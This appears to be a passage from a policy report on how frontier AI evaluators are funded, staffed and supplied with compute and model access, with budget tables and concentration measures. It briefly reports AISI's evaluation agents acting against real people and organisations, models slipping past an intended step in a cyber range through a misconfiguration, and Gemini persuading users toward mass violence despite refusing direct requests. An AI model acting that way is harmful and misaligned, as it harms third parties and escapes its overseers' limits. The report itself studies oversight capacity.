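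The American fiscal year begins on 1 October, but on 12 November 2026 the relevant Senate spending bill was still a draft for committee use (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026). A separate bill, which the House Science Committee advanced in June, would put the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Even if that bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

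IFP also suggests other sources of funding. The Commerce Department could move money from a research account of about $1.1bn at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses the centre. Congress could also create a foundation to let companies and philanthropies support the agency's work. A foundation might pay for things that appropriations don't, but its donors could include the companies whose models the centre tests.

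AISI has had much more money. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned £66m for 2025/26 and then £60m a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, to maintain current operations. Because the £60m doesn't rise with inflation, it will buy less each year even if the cost of running models stays the same. The £240m reported in Civil Service World's *Spending Review* is the total for those four years, not extra money.

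In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120m, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not specify the number of years, but if AISI received the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its budget would rise to £100m a year. The Budget also included £40m, separate from AISI's funding, for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

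The dollar equivalents in the table use the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120m as $161m.

| Body | Amount | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66m ($89m) | 2025/26 | Planned allocation |
| AISI | £60m a year ($81m) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned allocation |
| AISI | £120m ($161m) in total | Not stated | Addition announced in October 2026 |
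| US centre | Up to $10m | Fiscal year 2026 | Appropriation |
| US centre | $10m in total | Fiscal years 2025 and 2026 | Loan |
| US centre | $27m | Fiscal year 2027 | President's request |

On these figures, AISI received about six times as much in 2025/26 as the US centre had for fiscal year 2026. This ratio overstates the difference in spending on testing, because AISI also funds outside research and reports more than £15m in grant funding. The US centre spends some of its money on technical standards. DSIT warns that its figures are a guide and may not match final spending, and the president's $27m is only a request.

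The table covers only these two countries. A fair comparison with the EU AI Office would need a figure for testing alone, because the office also enforces the AI Act. A separate testing figure would also be needed for any evaluation body in Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore or South Korea that shares staff or a budget with a larger institution.

AISI also funds research jointly with public bodies, companies and philanthropies through its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants, and AISI says new partners brought the project's total funding to £27m. Adding the £27m to AISI's budget would overstate AISI's spending, because the total includes other funders' money, and might also count AISI's own contribution twice.

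A pooled fund protects researchers against the loss of one funder only if no funder provides too large a share. If ten funders each gave £2.7m of the project's £27m, losing one would cost the project 10% of its money. If a single funder gave £20m of the total, losing it would cost the project 74%.

### Who owns the computing power

Governments own some of the computing power that evaluators can use. Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers access to public supercomputers, and the government's 2025 spending plans included expanding it twentyfold, according to Civil Service World. Out-Law News reports that the government also pledged up to £750m for a supercomputer in Edinburgh that scientists at all British universities could use. That is more than twelve times AISI's planned yearly budget.

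A public supercomputer can't run a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights. A government therefore needs the developer's permission to test a closed model, however much computing power it has. Evaluators can still use public machines for open-weight models and for the simulated networks in cyber tests.

Cloud companies rent out computing power and can donate it to evaluators as credits. A credit covers use of the donor's machines up to a certain value and usually can't be spent anywhere else. Cloud companies also sell access to some closed models, and credits may cover that access, but only if the developer allows it. Several of the largest cloud companies have invested in frontier developers or build their own models, so a donor may have an interest in the evaluation's result.

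Developers can give credits for using their own models. The largest recent British example is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats but will not evaluate models itself. The Treasury has promised £100m for the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200m in model credits. If the companies value the credits at the prices customers pay, providing them probably costs less than £200m. The companies also set those prices, so they can change how much the credits buy. If the cost of running the newest models triples in a year, the same credits will pay for only a third as many runs.

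An evaluator of a closed model therefore usually has to pay the company it is testing or accept free usage from it. Free usage lets a small evaluator run tests it could not otherwise afford. But an evaluator that relies on free credits has no budget to replace them if the developer stops giving them, while one that pays can at least spend the money on testing another company's model.

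## Where expert evaluators work and who pays them

An evaluator with model access and money still needs people who can run the tests, and there are few of them. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. The Star reports roughly 100 employees in total, which is probably too low, since AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

The US centre is much smaller than AISI, which has more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre would then have about 30 people if Transformer counted only 100 at AISI, and more if it counted the other teams. As another rough check, the centre's $15m budget for 2026 would pay for about 43 people at the $350,000 a post that IFP assumed, leaving nothing for computing power.

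The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Many of them write guidance, enforce the law or promote the use of AI, so the number who could test a model is much smaller. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give money away, describes all three bodies as small teams that need outside expertise even to fulfil their basic mandates. The charity was explaining why it funds outside experts, but the staff numbers support its description.

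METR and Apollo Research each had at most a few dozen employees in 2025. Both have since agreed to place six people inside a developer. An evaluator with 40 staff could supply six such teams only if it stopped almost all its other work.

Probably no more than a few hundred people outside the developers evaluate frontier models full time. Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking abilities for developers, doesn't have to publish a headcount, and neither do the developers. The developers' own evaluators are the hardest to count because a researcher who helps train a model may also test it.

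### The scarcest skills

Many universities and companies train people in machine learning, but far fewer people know enough about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons to judge whether a model's advice would work. Fewer still can also build the software for a test. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings, including one for a senior software engineer on its chemical and biological team. At least four were general calls for expressions of interest, so the institute may have wanted to hire more than eight people.

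Some of this work also requires a security clearance. An evaluator who has never seen the secret details of a weapon can't tell whether a model has revealed them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* makes this point about secret data in general, though it notes that evaluators can do much of their work without classified information. In the United States, a government agency or a contractor with classified work normally has to sponsor a person's clearance. A nonprofit funded by donations may therefore be unable to get its biologists cleared.

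Developers also need some expertise that they can't simply hire. Anthropic, for example, turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the government agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, to test what its models knew about nuclear weapons.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, thinks outside testers can't replace government reviews. He said in November 2026 that they lacked both the security clearances and the capacity, MeriTalk reports. Gottheimer was promoting his own bill for compulsory government reviews, but he seems right about nuclear weapons. His argument is weaker for hacking, because private companies employ many of the best experts.

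Governments would also need more staff than they have. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged US centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. A quarter to a third of all its employees would work on security, including trying to break a model's safeguards and testing whether the model could help make weapons. If the centre now has about 30 people, it would have to hire at least 50 more specialists.

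### The pay gap

According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research organisation, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the cap on most federal salaries, and senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. The cap was $195,200 in 2025, which puts pay at about $390,000 for a new PhD and at least $976,000 for a senior researcher.

British government pay is almost the same as American government pay. AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. The Star reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

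The comparison is a little unfair to governments because company packages usually include shares, which may lose their value, while government jobs often offer better pensions and more security. The Federation was also arguing for a new laboratory that could pay more, so it had a reason to emphasise the gap. But even a much smaller gap would matter, and governments can't close it by raising a few salaries. If the US centre paid every employee $976,000, its 2026 budget would cover 15 people.

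People still take these jobs. Some of AISI's staff call their job a "tour of duty", and Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. The Federation says many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts despite drastically lower pay, because they want more freedom to choose and publish their research. AISI can offer only part of that freedom, since it keeps much of its work private.

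Slow hiring may lose candidates who would have accepted the pay. Federal rules make it hard to recruit technical staff quickly, which matters when a model can become outdated within months. Under the plan for an enlarged centre, special hiring authorities would allow it to skip some of the normal steps, and it would offer higher pay scales and retention bonuses.

The Federation's other proposal is a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that a private organisation runs for a government agency. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is one. Such a laboratory can set its own salaries but still has to fund them. The Software Engineering Institute, which the Federation uses as a comparison, has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130m, or $186,000 per employee to cover all its expenses. That is barely half of what IFP allowed for a single technical post. Recent laboratories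 of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

### Moving between evaluators and companies

Many people who run government institutes used to work for the companies they now test. Jade Leung led a team at OpenAI before she became AISI's chief technology officer. She also became its vice-chair in September 2026, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Between them, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US centre, once led OpenAI's work on making its language models behave as intended.

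People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year. He says in The Star's article on AISI that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework".

The main argument for governments hiring former AI company employees is their knowledge. AISI's researchers don't learn how companies train their top models, but someone who spent three years training such models has a good idea of where to look for problems. Former employees also know which questions a company can answer easily and which answers are evasive. A government that refused to hire them would have to recruit from a very small pool.

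The objection is that evaluators may go easy on a company they hope to join, even if no one bribes them. A researcher deciding whether to call a result "concerning" or "inconclusive" may think of the old colleagues, and perhaps the future boss, who will read the report. Outsiders would find this bias very hard to detect, because a cautious conclusion looks much the same whether the motive was scientific or personal.

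Shares are easier to deal with, but selling them can be expensive for their owners. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. The company was worth about $4bn in early 2023, and The Star reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900bn. At that valuation, $10,000 of stock sold at the 2023 price would be worth about $2.25m, ignoring the effect of new shares. Many of the best candidates hold shares like these, so a strict rule requiring them to sell adds to the pay gap.

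Politics can also stop experts from moving from AI companies into government. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over the US centre. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

A ban on hiring from AI companies would probably do more harm than good while there are so few specialists. It seems better to make recruits sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's models for a time, and delay any move to a company they have recently tested. California's new law on AI auditors takes roughly this approach. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a firm can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the audited company within the previous 12 months.

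Accounts differ on when auditors can take a job with the company they audit. A bill summary published by CalMatters describes a ban on negotiating for or accepting such a job during the audit. KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors* reports that the ban lasts until 12 months after the audit ends. The difference matters because an auditor who can start work at the company a week after signing the report has much the same incentive as one who has already accepted the job.

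### How independent evaluators pay their way

METR relies on donations. It has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free model access and usage credits from them. One of its largest donations came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists. METR can therefore still pay its staff if a developer dislikes its findings, but it might not be able to run its next experiment if that developer withdraws access or credits.

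Irregular, a security company, sells its services to AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it raised $80m from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI, so it profits both when OpenAI does well and when Irregular keeps OpenAI as a customer. This doesn't show that Irregular's tests are biased. Irregular would soon lose its reputation if it missed obvious flaws. Developers want to know about weaknesses that could embarrass them, but they have less reason to pay for a public report saying that a model should not be released.

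Epoch AI has received both grants and money from AI developers. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems for an early version of FrontierMath, and could see most of the solutions. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. Even if no scores were falsified, this was a problem because other companies were competing on a test that OpenAI owned, and the public didn't know.

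FAR.AI, a nonprofit, uses donated money to test AI models. Its testers found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge, which gave FAR.AI $500,000 in 2026.

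That grant paid for manipulation tests that FAR.AI was developing with a group working for the EU AI Office. Founders Pledge gave another nonprofit, Apart Research, $200,000 for similar work. Founders Pledge explained that the AI Office had the legal duty to enforce standards on manipulation but lacked the capacity, and that the nonprofits needed money before the office's powers took effect in August. So the AI Office, the one regulator that can legally demand access to a model, relied partly on private donors to have its tests ready.

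Evaluators have no common rule on what money they can accept. Anthropic proposes that the law require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A ban on financial interests would clearly cover shares but might not cover a large annual fee, which is probably why Anthropic also suggests government funding or a common pool.

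### The dependence on Coefficient Giving

Most philanthropic money for this work has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes their money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures supplied over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. His estimate covers the whole field, not just evaluation, but Apollo Research, Epoch AI and SecureBio have all received grants from this source.

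Other funders are much smaller. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave $763,000 to three projects on evaluation. Open Philanthropy offered about $40m, more than 50 times as much, in a single call for technical safety research in 2025.

Coefficient Giving has also funded some of the people who write about evaluators. It is the main funder of Transformer, as the magazine discloses, and has supported IFP, which produced the most detailed cost estimate for the US centre. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but if Coefficient Giving made a mistake about which evaluators to fund, many of the people best placed to criticise it would be its grantees.

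Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so philanthropic funding is less separate from the industry than it looks, even if nobody at Coefficient Giving has ever tried to influence a test. A fall in the value of AI companies could reduce the money available for grants just as developers were cutting their own safety budgets.

One large funder of AI safety, the Future Fund, has already disappeared. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched it in February 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100m that year, and perhaps as much as $1bn, to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. By the end of June it had committed $132m through 262 grants and investments.

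In November, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not repay them. The fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

When FTX went bankrupt, some grantees had already hired staff or signed leases because they had been promised grants. Others had received their grants but didn't know whether they could safely spend them, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes reclaim money it gave away. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, decided to return $1.25m, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

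Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding. But it also paused most new commitments in the same areas, because it expected less money to be available overall and had to become more selective. Some grantees who had lost one funder therefore found the other harder to persuade. Those that Open Philanthropy did fund became more dependent on it.

FTX's collapse was unusual because it involved fraud, for which Bankman-Fried was later convicted. An honest funder leaving the field can give a year's notice and make a final grant. But a grantee can't know in advance which kind of exit it will face, and an organisation with two months of savings would be in trouble after either a fraud or an ordinary change of priorities.

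### Who will audit the companies

New laws will soon give evaluators a source of income that doesn't depend on philanthropists. Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. California has set rules for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also promised in the White House accord of 29 September 2026 to have an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) and other press reports.

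| Measure | Must companies have an audit? | What it provides | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Yes, every year | An independent audit of compliance with the law and of internal controls | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| **California SB 813** | No | State recognition for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations | 1 January 2027 |
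| **California AB 1405** | No | Compulsory registration and independence rules for auditors | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| **White House accord** | No, the promise is not legally binding | An external auditor for each company that signed | Signed 29 September 2026 |

Illinois's audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and has adequate internal controls. Those obligations include following a published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job and must report any important departure from the law. State officials can read the reports, and the public gets a summary.

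This is a different job from testing a model, because an auditor may find that a company ran every test it promised, recorded the results and told its directors, without finding out whether the tests were any good. So the law will create more work for people who understand compliance than for people who can tell whether a model's anthrax recipe would work. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law goes further and would have an evaluator examine the models and say publicly whether it disagrees with the company's assessment of the risks.

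The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois law sets independence criteria, including financial ones, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that it has detailed requirements for competence and conflicts of interest. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. Milad Pira, a professor at California State University, Bakersfield, told KERO that who pays matters less than "whether the auditor can tell the truth without consequences". That is a good test, but losing a large client is one such consequence, so who pays still matters.

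California's SB 813 gives companies a reason to get audited voluntarily. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the court can consider whether the company had an SB 813 audit, though the audit is not conclusive. This could create a lot of demand for audits, because companies spend heavily to reduce legal risk. Mondaq says that neither of California's new AI laws requires a company to get an audit, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also calls SB 813 voluntary. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading on this point.

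Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. The order also asked officials to consider placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. The state must publish its criteria for these organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

Whether enough auditors exist depends on the kind of audit. Suppose eight developers qualify in Illinois and each audit takes as much work as Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, which took six people four months. Each audit would then take two person-years and all eight would take 16, which a few firms could supply. A draft federal bill, which had little chance in the current Congress according to Transformer, would require audits twice a year by federally licensed auditors. At the same effort per audit, the total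 would double to 32 person-years.

Trade groups representing technology companies opposed California's AB 1405, telling legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked proper standards and sufficient resources. Their argument is partly circular, since few firms will train auditors before anyone has to hire them. But legislators repeatedly dropped audit requirements from earlier bills. The committee that examined SB 813 thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could carry out an audit and to what standard, which the new laws begin to set.

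Accounting firms will probably fill much of the gap, because licensed accountants automatically meet some of AB 1405's requirements and already know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. California has also created demand for more specialised auditors. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that another new law, SB 1119, will require companies that run companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits.

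The shortage will be worse for audits that involve testing a model for dangerous abilities, because they need the same few hundred people who now work for AISI, the US centre and the nonprofits. An auditing firm with developers as clients can charge enough to pay these people far more than £145,000. Unless the laws also lead more people to train as evaluators, some of the new auditors will come from the public institutes, which would then have fewer staff to do their own checks of the companies' models.

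## How to measure dependence on a few suppliers

Evaluators get access from a handful of developers, much of their money from a few governments and one foundation, and their staff from a pool of a few hundred specialists. Measuring this dependence makes it easier to judge how fragile the arrangement is. Suppose five funders pay for all the world's evaluation, with shares of 80%, 10%, 4%, 3% and 3%.

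### Two measures of concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared shares. For the five funders it is:

0.80² + 0.10² + 0.04² + 0.03² + 0.03² ≈ 0.65

The index is 1 when a single supplier provides everything, and it approaches 0 when there are many small suppliers. Squaring the shares gives the largest ones most of the weight, so the biggest funder alone accounts for 0.64 of the 0.65. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, which here is about 1.5, even though there are five funders. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces this interpretation to work by Adelman in 1969.

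American authorities square shares written as percentages rather than fractions, so the maximum score is 10,000 and the invented example scores about 6,500. They generally consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*). Five equal funders would exceed that, with a score of 2,000. But the authorities use this threshold to judge mergers, so it doesn't show how many funders evaluation needs.

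The other measure is the share that remains if the largest supplier leaves and nobody replaces it. For the five funders, this is 100% − 80% = 20%. Engineers use the same idea, called N − 1, to check whether a network can keep working without its largest part. The European Union requires its member states to calculate and simulate the effect of losing their largest piece of gas infrastructure.

The gas test compares what remains with demand on a day of exceptionally high use. An evaluation test should also account for need, though how many evaluations are essential is a matter of judgement. If the five funders paid for 50 evaluations a year and only ten were essential, the remaining 20% would be just enough to cover them. If 40 were essential, 30 of those would go unfunded.

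### Why neither measure is enough

Two systems can have almost the same index and respond very differently to a withdrawal. Two funders with 50% each give an index of 0.50, while one funder with 70% and thirty with 1% each give 0.49. Losing the largest funder leaves half the money in the first case and 30% in the second. The largest-supplier test measures this loss but not how the remaining funding is distributed. If 20% remains, it could come from twenty funders or from one that is about to leave as well.

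Both measures also depend on what counts as one supplier. Akimitsu puts the index for organisations producing frontier models at about 0.049 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. The same models are much more concentrated when grouped by country. Chinese organisations released 48% of them and American ones 41%, which gives an index of at least 0.40, equivalent to at most 2.5 countries with equal shares. Akimitsu's figure for 2026 is higher still, at 0.55, but it is provisional and covers only 23 models.

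Suppliers that look separate may also fail together. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Even unrelated suppliers can all be temporary. Adan and colleagues report that the team behind IrokoBench, a test of how well models handle African languages, pieced together computing credits from five sources. If the five gave equal amounts, the index would be 0.20, which looks healthy, but every credit had a time limit and the team documented no computing power beyond the project.

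### The scarcest input

The most serious problem is that evaluators need several inputs at once. Ten biologists without a model can't test anything. A simple formula captures this:

capacity = min(access, compute, staff)

The unit for each of the three inputs is the amount one full evaluation programme needs, and capacity is the smallest of the three numbers. Money is not a separate input because evaluators use it to buy computing power and staff. One could add authority as a fourth input.

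Suppose evaluators have enough access for six programmes, enough computing power for ten and enough staff for four. They can run four. If a cloud company that provides 60% of the computing power leaves, they can still run four. If half the staff leave, they can run only two. So losing a dominant supplier may do no harm when its input is plentiful, while a much smaller loss of a scarce input can reduce the number of programmes they can run.

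Suppose five funders each pay a fifth of the costs, so that losing any one of them leaves 80% of the money. If every model comes from companies in one country, and that country's government stops outsiders from testing them, access and capacity both fall to zero, even if the funders double their grants.

An input's share of the budget is therefore a poor guide to how much damage losing it would do. Akimitsu makes this point about gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. A large price rise hardly matters to a chipmaker, but without gallium it can't make the chip. Similarly, a developer may give an evaluator free access to its model, but the evaluator can't get that access from anyone else.

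For the most demanding tests, staff time is often scarcer than computing power. AISI's hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Two OpenAI models have since solved it, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. More computing credits would have done little to speed up the test's development.

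The formula is too strict for some work. Goyal, Cen and Ho found that extra computing power can partly make up for missing access on certain tasks. An evaluator cut off from closed models can also still test open-weight ones. The formula is close to right for testing what a closed model can do without its safeguards, because only the developer can switch them off.

### Where the single points of failure lie

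A single point of failure is a supplier whose departure alone would stop the work. Akimitsu grades every figure by how directly it comes from the evidence, and this section should do the same, because much of what follows is judgement. The table covers each input separately.

| Input | Who could stop it | What would remain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model before release | Its developer | Nothing for that model | Fact: nobody else can provide it |
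| Foreign evaluators' access to American models | The US government | Open-weight models and models from other countries | One reported case, in 2026. The reach of a future block is judgement |
| Philanthropic money | Good Ventures | Less than half | Todd's estimate for all AI safety funding in 2024 |
| AISI's core budget | The British government | Probably very little | Published budgets. The remainder is judgement |
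| Computing power | The United States | About a quarter | Measured by location, which is only a proxy for control |
| A rare skill or a specialised test | The only team that has it | Nothing until another team catches up | Judgement: no public count exists |

Access has the worst score because only the developer of a closed model can provide access to it. An evaluator who wants to test GPT-6.2 Astra can't use a rival's model instead, even if twenty developers compete for customers. The index for each closed model is therefore 1, and losing the largest supplier leaves evaluators with no access to that model.

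Several suppliers can amount to one if they share a home government, because that government can disrupt them all at once. In September 2026, a single White House request put AISI's access to new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic at risk. The White House reversed the decision in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

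The evidence for money and computing power is weaker. Todd estimated two years ago that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic funding, which would give an index above 0.25, equivalent to fewer than four equal funders. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in March 2025 and China about 15%, which gives an index of at least 0.58. But users abroad can rent many of these machines, and foreign companies own some of them.

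Skills are the hardest to measure. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people and organisations. It resumed most of the work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI still had its budget and computers during the pause. Other evaluators could carry on with their own cyber tests, but probably couldn't have taken over AISI's at short notice.

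METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, is another likely weak point. Each company had good reason to choose it, since few organisations have comparable experience. But if METR lost its funding or several senior staff, both companies could lose an embedded evaluator at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the same problem in British finance, where firms may each sensibly choose the same AI supplier, leaving the whole sector exposed if that supplier fails.

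Nobody can draw a complete map of suppliers from public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations in the AI industry, but such documents don't include private deals. Counting links also reveals little about how much each one matters.

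Combining the rows of the table into one score would be a mistake. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) objects to scoring national control over AI this way, citing the example of a regulator with strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. An average would make that regulator look moderately capable, while the scarcest-input formula shows that it can do very little.

### Countries with no testing body

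Very few countries have a public body that tests advanced AI. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts eleven members in the international network of AI safety institutes, and only two of them, Kenya and Singapore, are from the Global South. Even this count overstates how well poorer countries are represented, because Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world.

One result is that the testers know some languages much better than others. Adan and colleagues report that in a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network had no Indian member to check the Telugu and Hindi scoring. Kenya took part, but other institutes had built the scoring tools. The people most likely to notice a mistake therefore had the least control over the scoring, though Adan and colleagues can't show that this division of work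 caused the errors.

These errors matter because models tend to produce more harmful content in languages with little training data. In an earlier exercise, some models added a disclaimer in Kiswahili and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A government that reads only the English results could easily overestimate how safe a model is for its citizens.

Local uses also go untested. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, the new institutes focus on frontier risks such as biological and cyber threats, loss of control and election interference. A health ministry choosing a chatbot for rural clinics learns almost nothing from a test of whether the model can take over a corporate network. A distant institute may not think of tests like Kenya's fraud and phishing tasks.

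A government without its own testers has to rely on what others choose to publish. It can't repeat the tests or ask for a follow-up, and it may never see the results that AISI shares privately. If AISI stopped publishing, the government would have no say in that decision and would lose some of its best evidence about frontier models.

Wealth doesn't fully explain who runs the tests. Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model runs in the network's three published exercises. Canada may have chosen other work, or the reports may have left its runs out.

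Some local testing is cheap. A South African team built SAfriSenti, a language project, with university hardware, a little rented computing power and no outside funding. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a continental institute with advanced computing power and locally designed tools. The institute would still need developers' permission to test closed models.

### The case for concentration

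The scarcest-input formula helps to explain why a few large institutes may be better than many small ones. Suppose ten small institutes have plenty of computing power. Five have enough qualified staff for one programme each but no access, and the other five have enough access for one programme each but no qualified staff. Each institute has a capacity of zero, but if all ten merged, they could run five programmes.

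Zero Energy shows what a large institute can do. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security architecture. Most small institutes would struggle to assemble such a group or keep it together for five months. If ten of them tried separately, they would probably spend most of their time solving the same problems.

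Large institutes can also keep dangerous work secure more easily. Each additional evaluator adds a small risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time. If eight developers each dealt with ten institutes, they would have 80 arrangements to manage, compared with 16 if there were two institutes. Having fewer arrangements should also make each one faster, which matters when evaluators have only days before a release.

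Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has often helped other countries set up similar bodies and that nonprofits around the world use its tools. If AISI closed, copies of its open-source tools would keep working, but someone else would have to maintain them.

Even a large evaluator can make mistakes. AISI's own agents got out of control despite its resources. Help Net Security reports that in the Zero Energy test, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed the error, but a second team able to repeat the test would offer more protection than relying on one team to report its own mistakes.

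The case for concentration is strongest for building and running dangerous tests, where specialists need to work together in secure facilities. It is much weaker for money, because five funders can pay for one laboratory. It is also weaker for access, because security is a reason to limit the number of testers but doesn't require letting one government shut out all the foreign ones. Two institutes of equal size, each able to run the hardest tests, would keep most of the advantages of scale. Losing one would leave half the capacity, as long as no single company or government could cut off both.

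## Why one large supplier often carries a shared good, and when it stops

The British government gave AISI about six times as much in 2025/26 as the US centre had for fiscal year 2026, and Good Ventures probably supplies over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Many other governments and donors can read the published results and pay little or nothing towards them. Economists described a similar pattern in military alliances and other organisations in the 1960s, and explained it without assuming that the large contributor was generous or the others stingy.

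Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each bears the full burden of any effort they make but gets only part of the benefit. In a very large group, members usually gain too little to contribute voluntarily, which is why states collect taxes and trade unions want compulsory membership. A small group does better, especially if one member gains so much that it would rather provide the shared good alone than go without. The others then have little reason to add anything. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small" in an encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (2008).

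In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser applied the idea to countries. They define the "larger" member of an alliance as the one that puts the higher absolute value on the shared good. This is usually the richest country, but it could be a poorer one that borders the enemy.

### A worked example

Suppose that countries A, B and C all benefit from published evaluations, and that G is the total amount supplied. Each country's net benefit is:

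b × ln(G) − what it pays

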